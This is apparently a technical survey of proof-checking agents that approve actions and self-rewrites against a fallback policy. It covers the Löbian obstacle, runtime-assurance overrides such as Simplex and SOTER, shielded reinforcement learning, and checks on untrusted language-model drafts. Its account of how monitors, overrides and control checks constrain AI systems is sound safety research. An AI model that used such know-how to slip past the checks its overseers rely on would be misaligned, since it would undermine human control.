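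### Upgrades that leave every decision the same

Suppose the agent sorts its rain readings with a slow method, and the suggester proposes replacing it with merge sort. It is enough to prove that merge sort returns the same list for every input and finishes in time. Both versions of the agent then take the same actions and have equal value, so a target theorem with ≥ holds. The proof is about one routine and doesn't involve the reliability of T. It may take effort, as EasyProver's failure with a merge sort program showed, but no theorem rules it out.

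The same is true of a fixed program that doesn't use proofs, such as a new gate schedule for the whole winter. The agent can compare it with the fallback by calculation.

An agent can prove useful theorems about a component even if nobody fully understands why it works. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein expects a self-improving AI to prove theorems about all of its components. For image-processing code, the AI might prove a limit on the running time, or that the code works under assumptions that have held in a very large number of cases. The AI can recover from a mistake in such code, but Fallenstein doesn't think it could rely on past experience like this for the code that checks future rewrites.

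The difficulty begins when an upgrade leads the agent to act on proofs it would otherwise have missed. Suppose the agent spends the time saved by merge sort on a longer proof search. On some nights, the new version will find a proof the old one would have missed, and open the gate instead of leaving it shut. To prove this is an improvement, the agent has to show that it can rely on its future proofs.

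### What the agent has to prove about a successor

Soares worked out a set of conditions that are sufficient for approving a successor. The successor is another suggester-verifier agent with its own fallback policy and its own theory, T′. The current agent can prove the target theorem for installing it if T proves the following:

- The successor only ever takes its own fallback action or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
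- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the current fallback action.
- Whatever T′ proves is true.
- The proposed action really does install the successor.

Everything the successor does is at least as good as its fallback policy, which is at least as good as the current one. The agent can establish the first condition by reading the successor's code, which need not resemble its own. The conditions on the fallback policy and the installation depend on the environment. In Botworld, the agent can know the exact rules of the game, so it can prove that the installation will succeed.

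The difficult condition is that T′ proves only truths. The designers assumed the same of T when they decided to switch on the first agent, but the agent cannot repeat their argument if its successor also uses T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. So if T proved that all its comparisons with the new fallback were reliable, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make that fallback the worst policy possible. And if T proved the implication for 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent T can do, by Gödel's second theorem.

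An agent that reasons in ZFC therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that also reasons in ZFC, even if the only change is a better suggester. It can't approve one with stronger axioms either, since those axioms prove everything ZFC proves and more. So the agent can't give itself the extra axiom that would shorten a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols to a page.

The Löbian obstacle is separate from the general limit on judging arbitrary programs, which Moser and colleagues extend to gates that decide partly at random. The obstacle can prevent the agent from approving a successor even when the agent understands every line of the successor's code.

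The refusal is sometimes fortunate. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait with its code unchanged. If it trusted its future proofs, it could reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button if that is its fallback action. A good way around the Löbian obstacle has to let the agent approve safe successors without also letting it approve endless delay.

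### A fixed number of rewrites

The simplest way around this is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a version that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed earlier. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent has reached T₀ and can't approve any more successors by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this very satisfactory.

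However, seven is only an example, and the designers could start at a billion levels. One short rule generates all the levels, and anyone who believes that ZFC proves only truths has the same reason to believe each level above it. At one rewrite a second, a billion levels would last more than 30 years.

The agent may use up levels faster than it rewrites itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that keeps its code unchanged is, in effect, its own successor. So if EU depends on later decisions, the agent may have to go down a level whenever it accepts a proposal, even one that only moves the gate. A reservoir agent that decides once a night would still have enough levels for over two million years.

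Lower levels also prove less, but this probably matters little. If EU is computable, any theory with basic arithmetic can prove every strict advantage, so a successor at a lower level can still approve the same strictly better actions. But some of its proofs may be much longer because it lacks axioms that would shorten them. At T₀, the agent can still move the gate or install a faster sorting routine if the proof doesn't rely on later proofs.

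### Endless rewrites for a restricted class of goals

An agent can avoid running out of levels if it needs its successor's proofs to be reliable only for certain kinds of statement. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes such a method, which Fallenstein developed with Paul Christiano. The theories are numbered upward, so an agent using T₅ approves a successor using T₆, and there is always a next theory.

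Each Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, plus one more axiom:

If n does not encode a proof in ZFC of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can check the "if" part by calculation and so prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This argument cannot be carried out in Peano arithmetic for every n at once, because that would require proving that ZFC is consistent. This is how the sequence avoids the Löbian obstacle. If ZFC is consistent, every theory in the sequence proves only truths.

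Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving that all the next theory's theorems are true. But consistency is enough for claims that something holds at every time, if a finite calculation can check the claim at each time. Suppose T₆ proved that the gate never opens fully, but at some moment it does. In a computable environment, T₆ could also prove that the gate opens fully, by calculating what happens up to that moment, so T₆ would be inconsistent. A consistent T₆ therefore proves no false claims of this kind. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

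The restriction excludes the goal that the button gets pressed eventually, since no finite calculation can show that it never will be. It allows the goal that the button gets pressed before noon. Fallenstein and Soares note that their discounted target theorem also has the right form if a finite calculation can check each of its cases. The designers may already have chosen such an EU to avoid cases where a good action has no proof. If so, this method lets the agent rewrite itself endlessly without further restricting its goals.

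Each theory has theorems that the next one lacks, so each step loses some deductive power. But Fallenstein shows that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of mathematical strength, stop decreasing after some point, because ordinals can't decrease forever.

The method cannot extend much further. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses a theorem that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent, roughly, if it proves no false claim of the form "from some time onwards, this always holds". Steinhardt's condition for replacing an AI's action-choosing code has exactly this form. An agent whose target theorem is that condition can't use an endless sequence of such theories, although it could still make a large fixed number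 of rewrites.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC could therefore approve a successor that uses a large finite set of those axioms, at least for claims that a finite calculation could refute. That successor would have to choose a weaker set for its own successor, so the number of rewrites is again limited, but the first agent can make the limit as high as it likes by choosing a strong enough set at the start.

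Other proposals change what the agent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that the agent prove there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than prove safety directly. ("Tiling" usually means an agent's ability to approve successors similar to itself.) The agent can establish that there will be such proofs by reading the successor's code, without assuming that T's theorems are true. But this doesn't show that the successor is safe, so the designers have to supply the missing step themselves. The post describes the method as likely to be brittle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of "assertibility" to the agent's logic and considers restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof and studies agents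 that maximise expected utility.

### A successor gets credit only for its fallback

Even with a suitable T′, the agent may refuse very good upgrades, because Soares credits the successor only for its fallback policy. He assumes nothing about the successor's suggester, which might never return a valid proof.

This matters when the installation can fail. In one version of his argument, Soares allows for cosmic rays, unexpected faults and interference by other agents. The proof then has to show that

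P(installation fails) · (value if it fails) + P(it succeeds) · (value of the new fallback) ≥ value of the old fallback.

Suppose the reservoir agent's old fallback is worth 0.45 and the new one 0.50. A failed installation leaves the gate stuck and is worth 0.20. The successor would in fact achieve 0.90 with its better suggester.

| Chance of correct installation | Value that the proof credits | True value | Result |
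|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 · 0.50 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.47 | 0.9 · 0.90 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.83 | Approved |
| 80% | 0.8 · 0.50 + 0.2 · 0.20 = 0.44 | 0.8 · 0.90 + 0.2 · 0.20 = 0.76 | Refused |

If the agent refuses the upgrade and takes its fallback action, it loses 0.31. The upgrade is worth making if the chance of success is at least 36%, but this proof works only if the chance is at least about 83%.

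The rule is even stricter for an upgrade that improves only the suggester. The new fallback is still worth 0.45, so any chance of a failed installation brings the credited value below 0.45. The agent has to refuse the upgrade, even if the installation is 99.9% reliable and the new suggester is far better.

A clever suggester can avoid some of these refusals by changing the proposal:

- It can include a backup that restores the old program if the installation fails. If a failure is then worth 0.45, the proof credits 0.49 at an 80% chance of success, and the upgrade passes.
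- It can put plans that it has already found into the new fallback policy. If these raise the fallback's value to 0.70, the proof credits 0.60 even without a backup.

Neither method counts the new suggester's later discoveries. If the new fallback is no better than the old one, even a perfect backup lets the agent prove only a tie. A tie is enough for a target theorem that uses ≥, but a standard Gödel machine needs a strict improvement. It also has the further difficulty that its fallback is to keep running itself.

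Designers could also let the suggester rewrite itself without approval. The agent's guarantee holds for any suggester that affects the world only through the verifier, so a bad rewrite would waste time but do no harm. This approach works if EU covers only one night and no later decision affects it. If EU covers the whole winter, a proof about tonight's action has to account for the agent's decisions tomorrow, so it may have to rely on tomorrow's proofs. The agent therefore can't both plan ahead and avoid the Löbian obstacle this way.

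### Checking what the successor will do

Steinhardt thought that the Löbian obstacle arose from a naive style of proof, in which an agent tries to approve a successor just because the successor will demand proofs. He thought the agent should analyse what the new code does instead. To control the risk over a long series of changes, he suggested martingales, which are also behind the danger score for the reservoir. They can limit the chance of failure over very long periods, even if every step is partly random.

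When this approach works, it avoids both kinds of loss. Suppose the new suggester in the example compares 500 gate schedules using a method the agent can analyse, and the agent proves that the suggester will choose one worth 0.90. The proof doesn't depend on T′ being reliable, and it lets the agent count the full 0.90 instead of the fallback's 0.50. The upgrade then passes whether the chance of correct installation is 80% or only 40%.

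Fallenstein replied that this fails for successors whose design the agent can't follow. An AI's millionth version may use principles the first version doesn't understand, because the much more intelligent 999,999th version designed it. The first version needs a general argument that each version will approve only safe successors, and that argument runs into the Löbian obstacle. Simulation doesn't help either. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein says that an early rewrite has to keep working after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and the early AI doesn't have the resources to simulate that.

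Fallenstein accepted that martingales distribute risk between rewrites more flexibly, but thought the agent would still need extremely high confidence in most rewrites. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would give the agent at least a 99% chance of getting through a billion rewrites safely. With an independent risk of one in a million per rewrite, failure would be practically certain.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* makes a similar argument for proofs over statistical tests. If the axioms are true, the proofs add no new risk at each rewrite.

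Steinhardt's deeper doubt was that human reasoning doesn't seem to come close to running into Löb's theorem, so an AI may have other reliable ways to reason about itself. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the theorem, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence for a billion rewrites. Fallenstein also pointed out that Steinhardt was using the disputed argument himself. Steinhardt accepted that an AI would be safe if it changed its code only after proving the change safe, which assumes that what the AI proves is true.

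How much the agent loses depends on which upgrades it needs. A reservoir controller may do very well with successors that it can analyse in detail, and its suggester can look for designs that are easy to analyse. Fallenstein's reply is stronger for an AI whose best upgrades are valuable because they will discover things that the present version can't foresee. Analysis can show that such a successor finishes on time or never opens the gate fully, but it probably can't show how good the successor's discoveries will be.

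The agent can sometimes approve a successor it doesn't understand by limiting what that successor can do, as with the controller whose last line never lets the gate open more than halfway. Suppose T proves that on stormy nights, every gate setting between a quarter and half open is at least as good as leaving the gate shut. The suggester could then propose an opaque neural network that chooses the setting on those nights, with fixed code that keeps the setting within this range. But the network can't use a setting outside the range, even on a night when that would be best.

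## When does the fallback policy decide most of what the agent does?

The agent takes its fallback action whenever a valid proof fails to arrive, whether because no proof exists or because the suggester ran out of time. Over many decisions, this gives

average value = fallback value + acceptance rate × average gain when the agent accepts a proposal.

If the agent accepts a proposal in 2% of decisions and gains 0.5 each time, the suggester adds 0.02 · 0.5 = 0.01 to the average. If the agent accepts in 60% of decisions and gains 0.05 each time, the suggester adds 0.6 · 0.05 = 0.03.

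Whether 0.01 is a poor result depends on how much the agent could have gained. Over 1,000 nights at the reservoir, 20 of them stormy, an agent that finds a proof on every stormy night and on no other gains 20 · 0.5 = 10 in total, or 0.01 per night. If a shut gate is within 0.001 of the best possible action on every calm night, an agent without the proof requirement would gain at most 10.98, so the agent with proofs gets at least 91% of the possible gain. But if better actions were worth 0.3 more than a shut gate on every calm night, the agent without the requirement would gain 304, and the agent with proofs would get about 3% of that.

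The formula also gives every night equal weight. If a stormy night matters 100 times as much as a calm one, the 20 stormy nights carry two-thirds of the total weight, and the suggester raises the weighted average by about 0.34.

Concentrated stakes can also hurt the agent. Violent storms are unusual and urgent, so proofs may be missing on exactly the nights that matter most. Suppose the agent accepts a proposal on every calm night, gaining 0.01 each time, and takes its fallback action in every storm. It accepts proposals on 98% of nights, but it gains an average of only 0.0098 per night and misses an average of 0.01, more than half of the available gain.

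One can also start from the unchecked agent and ask how much the overrides change its total value. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this change for a safety override. The change is at most the override rate times the reward gap, divided by 1 − γ, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With overrides on 5% of steps, a gap of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the change is at most 0.5, out of a highest possible total of 100. An override can also leave the agent in a worse position for later steps, so the bound holds only if the gap includes those effects.

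### Plans that need a proof at every step

A plan with many steps is more likely to be interrupted than any single step is to be refused. If each step needs its own proof and the verifier accepts 95% of steps, a 20-step plan has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing without a refusal. On average, the agent completes about 12 steps before the first refusal or the end of the plan. For 90% of these plans to finish without a refusal, the verifier would have to accept about 99.5% of steps.

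This calculation assumes that refusals are independent. They may cluster instead, for instance because the world model has no terms for a certain kind of storm. If one plan in 20 fails at every step and the rest never fail, the acceptance rate per step is still 95%, and 95% of plans are accepted in full.

An interruption is especially harmful when a plan's early steps have drawbacks and the benefit comes later. One plan for the reservoir is to release water all afternoon to make room for the rain, then adjust the gate through the night. If the agent can count only on its fallback policy after the release, the release may look like a waste of water, in which case the verifier rejects the plan at the start. The same problem arises with upgrades when the agent credits a successor only with its fallback policy.

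The suggester can avoid this by proposing the whole night's plan as a single program with a single proof. The plan then needs to pass only once, but the proof is longer and the program must contain a response to whatever might happen overnight. If the suggester keeps separate proofs, it can still prepare alternatives for each step. Two independent chances at each step raise the per-step acceptance rate from 95% to 99.75%, and 95% of whole plans are accepted.

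A refusal can also help the suggester decide where to look next. In Song, Xu and colleagues' *CORE* (2026), a checker that rejects a step also identifies a set of choices that no valid plan can contain together. The search then returns to the latest of these choices instead of redoing the last step. *CORE* tests this on colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. With 30 points, the method needed a median of 134.5 checks, compared with 223.5 for a search that backs up one step at a time. The median fell to 90.5 with a better suggester, which put a correct colour first 60% of the time instead of 30%. But the method helps only while the agent is still planning, since the agent cannot take back water it has already released.

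### How the fallback changes what can pass

The better the fallback policy is, the better a proposal must be to be chosen over it. Suppose the suggester makes one proposal per decision, the proposals' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every good proposal has a proof.

| Fallback value | Acceptance rate | Average gain when accepted | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
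| 0.40 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.905 |

The agent with the lowest acceptance rate does best, so a low rate may just mean that the fallback is good.

This changes when the proofs are hard to find, because the target theorem requires an upper bound on the fallback's value. For a gate that stays shut, the proof of that bound takes one line. Suppose the designers replace the shut gate with a neural network that is worth 0.60, but the best upper bound the suggester can prove for it is 0.92. The schedule of gate settings worth 0.90 then fails because its value is below that bound, even though it is better than the network by 0.30. An agent that had time to prove the schedule's value would get 0.90 with the shut gate as its fallback but only 0.60 with the network, which is the better fallback.

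Proving that a policy beats "do nothing" is easy because inaction usually has simple consequences. If the designers want a more capable fallback, the suggester can still propose small changes to it, such as doing what the network does but never shutting the gate completely in a storm. The proof then only has to cover the cases where the changed policy and the fallback differ.

A Gödel machine's fallback is to go on running itself, which is about as complicated as a fallback can be. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this prevents the machine from proving that any rewrite is strictly better. If left unmodified, the machine would continue to act on proofs in T, which it cannot prove consistent. If T were inconsistent, its suggester might happen to submit the best possible policy along with a proof that exploits the contradiction, and the verifier would accept it. The machine cannot rule this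 out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite would do better than leaving itself alone.

This scenario is far-fetched, but even a machine that could assume T's consistency would need an upper limit on the value of everything it might discover by waiting.

The argument has exceptions. If EU is computable, T can in principle prove what the unmodified self would do by tracing that self's program step by step, but this takes at least as long as running the program. Circumstances can also limit what any policy could achieve later. If the gate's motor is about to lose power for the night, no later discovery can move the gate, so the proof doesn't need to involve T's consistency.

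A simple fallback avoids the problem only if it is simple for the whole period that EU covers. If EU covers the winter, "keep the gate shut tonight and carry on as before" is not simple, because it includes all the agent's later decisions. "Keep the gate shut until spring" is simple and easy to beat, but after a single night without a proof, the suggester would have no influence until spring.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

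The original Simplex architecture had a permanent fallback much like that one. Engineers have used this design for more than two decades to run control programs that they cannot verify. In the version described in Phan, Grosu and colleagues' *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each command. A decision module checks whether the command could, within one time step, put the system in a state from which a simple baseline controller might not keep it safe. If so, the baseline controller takes over. The three parts correspond to the suggester, the verifier and the fallback policy. However, the decision module does its own calculation instead of checking a proof supplied with the command, and it tests only for safety.

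In the original design, the baseline controller stayed in charge until someone manually re-enabled the advanced one. If the module passes 99.9% of commands and the advanced controller issues ten a second, the advanced controller stays in charge for only about 100 seconds on average. Later versions therefore switch back automatically. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module returns control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable.

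Phan and colleagues built such a version for a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its baseline controller brakes, turns in a safe direction and drives on. The module overrode the neural network in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points, or 4.6%. In those runs, the baseline controller ran the rover for an average of 156 steps, more than a typical run took with the network alone. By a rough estimate, the fallback decided 5% of all steps.

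*SOTER* (2018) applied the same idea, usually called runtime assurance, to drones. An ordinary, untrusted autopilot finished a test course in 10 seconds but could collide with obstacles. A verified safe controller took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. The combination therefore kept 10 of the 14 seconds that the untrusted autopilot saved, or about 71%, even though the safe controller intervened several times. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers intervened 109 times, and the untrusted ones were in control more than 96% of the time.

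There were also 34 crashes in those 104 hours. In each case, the decision module switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. The researchers expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent this. The crashes do not disprove the safety theorem, because it assumes guaranteed timing, which the tested system lacked.

In aviation, the untrusted controller can be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The manoeuvre is useless for completing a mission, but it only has to work for a few seconds.

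How often an override acts depends partly on how accurately its check identifies the situations from which the fallback can keep the agent safe. At full speed, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, so with its safety margins it must stay at least 0.41 metres from any obstacle. If its designers could prove only half its braking power, the limit would be 0.61 metres, and the baseline controller would take over more often without making the rover any safer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how fast checks that engineers prepare in advance become too cautious when the underlying certificates are restrictive. Slow checks have a similar effect. SOTER's decision module must allow for anything the untrusted controller might do over two checking periods, so with a longer period it has to switch to the fallback further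 from an obstacle.

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), researchers trained programs to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, and fly a small drone. Each program normally chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the pendulum program had a fixed waiting time and could learn only the commands, the override acted on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like a standard textbook controller. The override was helpful when the programs could choose their own timing, where longer waits are better because they save communication. Without it, the average time between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum program and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for the cart program.

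### Checks before and after training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a shield that enforces a formally stated safety rule. The shield can either give the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the program's choice only when it is unsafe.

Engineers can add a shield to a finished program or use it from the start of training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. To build a shield, the researchers divide the possible situations into regions and list the moves between them, much as in Steinhardt's method. The shield allows an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. The researchers estimate the effects of actions by simulation,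 so the shields have no strict guarantee of safety, but tests didn't show any of the shields they used to be unsafe.

In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. When the shield blocked an action, there was sometimes more than one safe replacement, and the researchers tried different ways of choosing among them.

| Shield | Average cost | Interventions per run |
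|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training, replacement chosen for fewer interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Added after training, replacement chosen for lower cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Present during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

Training with the shield cut the cost by 39%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a program trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that the shield forbids, so each intervention disrupts it. In the middle rows, the late shield that intervened most had the lowest cost of the three, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean better performance. Across the paper's tasks, programs with no shield and low penalties for unsafe behaviour had the lowest costs, but they broke the safety rules.

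A rigorous check can take much longer than an estimate. For the simpler task of keeping a ball bouncing, the simulation method built a shield in 19 minutes, while a tool that calculates strict bounds took 41 hours. With a coarser time step, the same tool ran for more than 24 hours and then classified even the starting position as unsafe, although a safe strategy existed. If the agent relied on that result, the fallback policy would decide everything it does.

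In the best case, training with a safety filter does not lower long-run performance. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that if the filter is permissive enough, a program that learns the best behaviour possible under it and keeps using it does as well in the long run as the best safe program. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended this to contests between two players who both act safely. They call a filter perfect if it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never alters a safe action. Any safe improvement a player could make without the filter would pass through it unchanged, so a player who has found the best strategy under the filter cannot gain by switching to another safe one.

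One test of this idea used four-legged robots that try to cross each other's goal line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. In simulation, robots that trained with a filter and kept it afterward won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. The filter was itself learned, so this result is evidence about how training adapts to a check, not about formal proofs.

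These results suggest that the suggester in a suggester-verifier agent should train with the verifier in place, so that it doesn't first learn kinds of actions the verifier will reject. But a verifier that requires proofs is not perfect in Wu and colleagues' sense, since it also blocks good actions that lack proofs. Training can bring the agent closer to the best action it can prove within the budget, but no further. The suggester may also get better at finding proofs, which would enlarge the set of actions it can prove in time.

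### What the proposer learns from a refusal

How a program learns from overrides can affect whether it stops proposing unsafe commands. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train controllers to balance a pendulum. In the first, the baseline controller replaced each unsafe command and the program learned only from the replacement, so it received no information about what was wrong with its own command. The finished controllers still produced an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. In the second, the program recorded its own unsafe command along with a large penalty, and the finished controllers produced no unsafe commands.

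*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that programs learned better when they received a negative reward for each action the shield blocked. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found in its benchmark that a penalty for needing correction worked best. It also found that replacing an unsafe action outright gave very good results with few interventions, while moving it to the nearest safe action led to more interventions.

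Feedback can also reduce overrides after deployment. Phan and colleagues' rover kept learning whenever the baseline controller was in charge. They tested its network alone from 1,000 starting points, before and after this extra learning. The number of runs that would have triggered an override fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. They also gave a poorly trained network control of a simulated insulin pump, where the fallback was to switch off the pump. The module overrode the network in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. An acceptance rate measured in an agent's first weeks may therefore be a poor guide to later rates.

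A program can also learn to rely on the override. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 programs, some with overrides and some without. In a simplified spacecraft-docking task, programs trained with an override succeeded 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. Penalizing each intervention made this dependence less common. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), by contrast, programs still performed well after the researchers removed the shield, especially if the researchers phased it out gradually.

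Dependence can waste the suggester's ability, although it does not endanger a suggester-verifier agent, because the verifier is always there. If a suggester gets full credit for the results of fallback actions, it has little reason to look for its own proposal when the fallback does tolerably well.

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work in this area, they found that many comparisons had given the safe methods easier starting positions or more careful tuning. After they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. In their own experiments, the most reliable training method used penalties for unsafe behaviour and no override. That method isn't an option if the training itself has to be safe. The benefit of training under a shield therefore depends on the task. In the small grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026),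 for example, shielded programs earned high rewards early, while an unshielded one eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept breaking the safety rule.

### Checking for improvement as well as safety

Nearly all of these systems prove that an action is safe, not that it is at least as good as the fallback. A safety check accepts every safe action, including useless ones. The drone could circle over an empty field without triggering an override. So the acceptance rate under a target theorem would probably be lower than the 96% in SOTER.

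Safety checks also avoid the difficulty of a complicated fallback because, like the specifications in guaranteed safe AI, they need no upper bound on the fallback's value. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback's behaviour while the system is running instead of verifying the fallback beforehand, so even a neural network can serve as one. In their tests, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft never collided, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Such a check would not be enough for a target theorem, because it is too brief to show that the network would do no better than the proposal.

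In an emergency, though, a target theorem may be less restrictive than a strict safety check. If every available action carries a serious risk of flooding, the safety check rejects them all, but the agent can still prove a target theorem stating that one action is better than another.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, come closer to a suggester-verifier agent because they check both things. Their fallback is an optimisation program that calculates a good action at every step but can be slow. An untrusted source, which may be a language model, drafts several steps ahead. One check simulates the draft and cuts it off before the first step that breaks a hard constraint, such as a battery's capacity. The other requires that

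cost of the drafted steps + V(state afterwards) ≤ V(state now) + a small tolerance,

where V is the estimated cost of leaving everything from that state on to the fallback. The agent carries out the longest part of the draft that passes both checks. If not even the first step passes, the fallback acts. A rejected step thus doesn't waste the accepted steps before it.

The agent checks the constraints exactly, but it relies on a neural network that Zhou and colleagues trained to estimate V. They used past cases to measure how large the network's errors tend to be. So the agent has a firm guarantee about constraints but only a statistical one about cost, and even that allows it to do slightly worse than the fallback. Calculating exactly what the optimiser would achieve takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues face the same problem as designers with a complicated fallback.

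The same source of drafts was tested with three kinds of check on a household battery. The share of optimiser calls the agent avoids is roughly the share of steps the drafts decide.

| Check | Optimiser calls avoided | Extra cost compared with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | 100% | 44.5% |
| Constraints and estimated cost | 60.4% | 0.63% |
| The same, with a margin for errors in the estimate | 37.2% | 0.02% |

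This comparison directly measures the difference between the two requirements. Every draft was safe, so a check for safety alone never called the fallback, and the agent did much worse than if it had always used the fallback. Requiring roughly equal cost reduced the drafts' share of the decisions to between 37% and 60%. The right-hand column shows that, on average, the accepted drafts saved the agent time but had no other benefit.

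Zhou and colleagues also tried six language models as sources of drafts. One of them, Gemma-4-12B, broke a constraint in 98% of runs when it controlled the battery directly. With the checks in place it broke none, and its drafts still replaced 66.7% of the optimiser calls, at an extra cost of 3.2%. A model's size did not predict how many of its drafts would pass. In a controlled test, the researchers mixed the optimiser's own actions with random ones, and the share of calls avoided rose from 24% with only random actions to 90% with only the optimiser's. When a source was designed to break constraints, the checks rejected all of its drafts and the fallback acted at every step.

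The agent saved the most time where the optimiser was slowest. When the task was to plan which power stations to run over 48 steps, the optimiser took about 98% or more of the running time. With drafts from a small language model, Qwen3-8B, the agent finished almost three times as fast on average, but its plans cost 2.1% more.

Accepted proposals sometimes beat the fallback. Zhou and colleagues trained a source of battery proposals on one season and tested it on 18 days from another. The agent's costs were 13.7% lower on average than those of the fallback, an optimiser, and lower on 15 of the 18 days. They attribute this to the optimiser recalculating at every step, which makes it short-sighted, while an accepted proposal commits the agent to several steps at once. On days like those in the training data, the agent with a learned cost check beat the optimiser only half the time.

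## Does a weaker requirement than a full proof keep more of the power?

The target theorem requires a complete proof for each action that its EU is at least as high as the fallback's. Designers could relax this by letting the suggester prove something easier, cover many actions with one proof, or propose actions whose EU is slightly below the fallback's. They could also let the agent accept evidence other than a written proof. Each change lets more good actions through, but also some worse ones that the full requirement would have stopped.

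### Proving a safety limit

Suppose the agent accepts any program that provably never opens the gate more than halfway. The proof doesn't involve the fallback or the program's benefits, so it can be short even for a neural network whose value nobody can calculate.

However, the agent no longer has a guaranteed minimum. A program that shuts the gate in dry weather and opens it halfway in storms is worth half of 0.8 plus half of 0.8, or 0.80. A program that does the reverse is worth half of 0.6 plus half of 0, or 0.30, which is worse than always leaving the gate shut. Both programs keep to the limit, so the agent accepts whichever one the suggester submits. Zhou and colleagues measured the same loss in a household battery, which cost 44.5% more to run when the agent checked only hard constraints.

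Proving a limit on the probability of the worst outcome can restore a floor on expected utility (EU). If the chance of a flood is provably at most 0.1%, and every outcome without a flood is worth at least 0.6, then EU is at least 0.999 · 0.6, or about 0.599, which is higher than the shut gate's 0.40. So where one disaster dominates the stakes, a safety proof can be nearly as useful as a target theorem.

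Safety properties are also easier to keep through upgrades, because they don't depend on how good an upgrade is. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) follows a self-improving software system through a dozen stages of development. The main property is that no action can bypass the safety check, and a program tests this in every state of a simplified model of limited size. The developers also run the program on deliberately broken models to confirm that it can detect violations. The property held at every release, although new abilities usually required additional properties. This is weaker than a proof about the running system, because the test doesn't prove anything about larger models.

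### One proof for a whole program

Reusing a general theorem on many nights keeps the full guarantee, because it implies the target theorem on each night. Designers can weaken the requirement by asking only that a program do at least as well as the fallback policy on average. Suppose a program gains 0.50 over the fallback on one night in ten and loses 0.02 on the others. Its average gain is 0.1 · 0.50 − 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.032, so it passes. Once the program has passed, the agent needs no proofs on a stormy night, and a refusal can't interrupt a plan halfway through.

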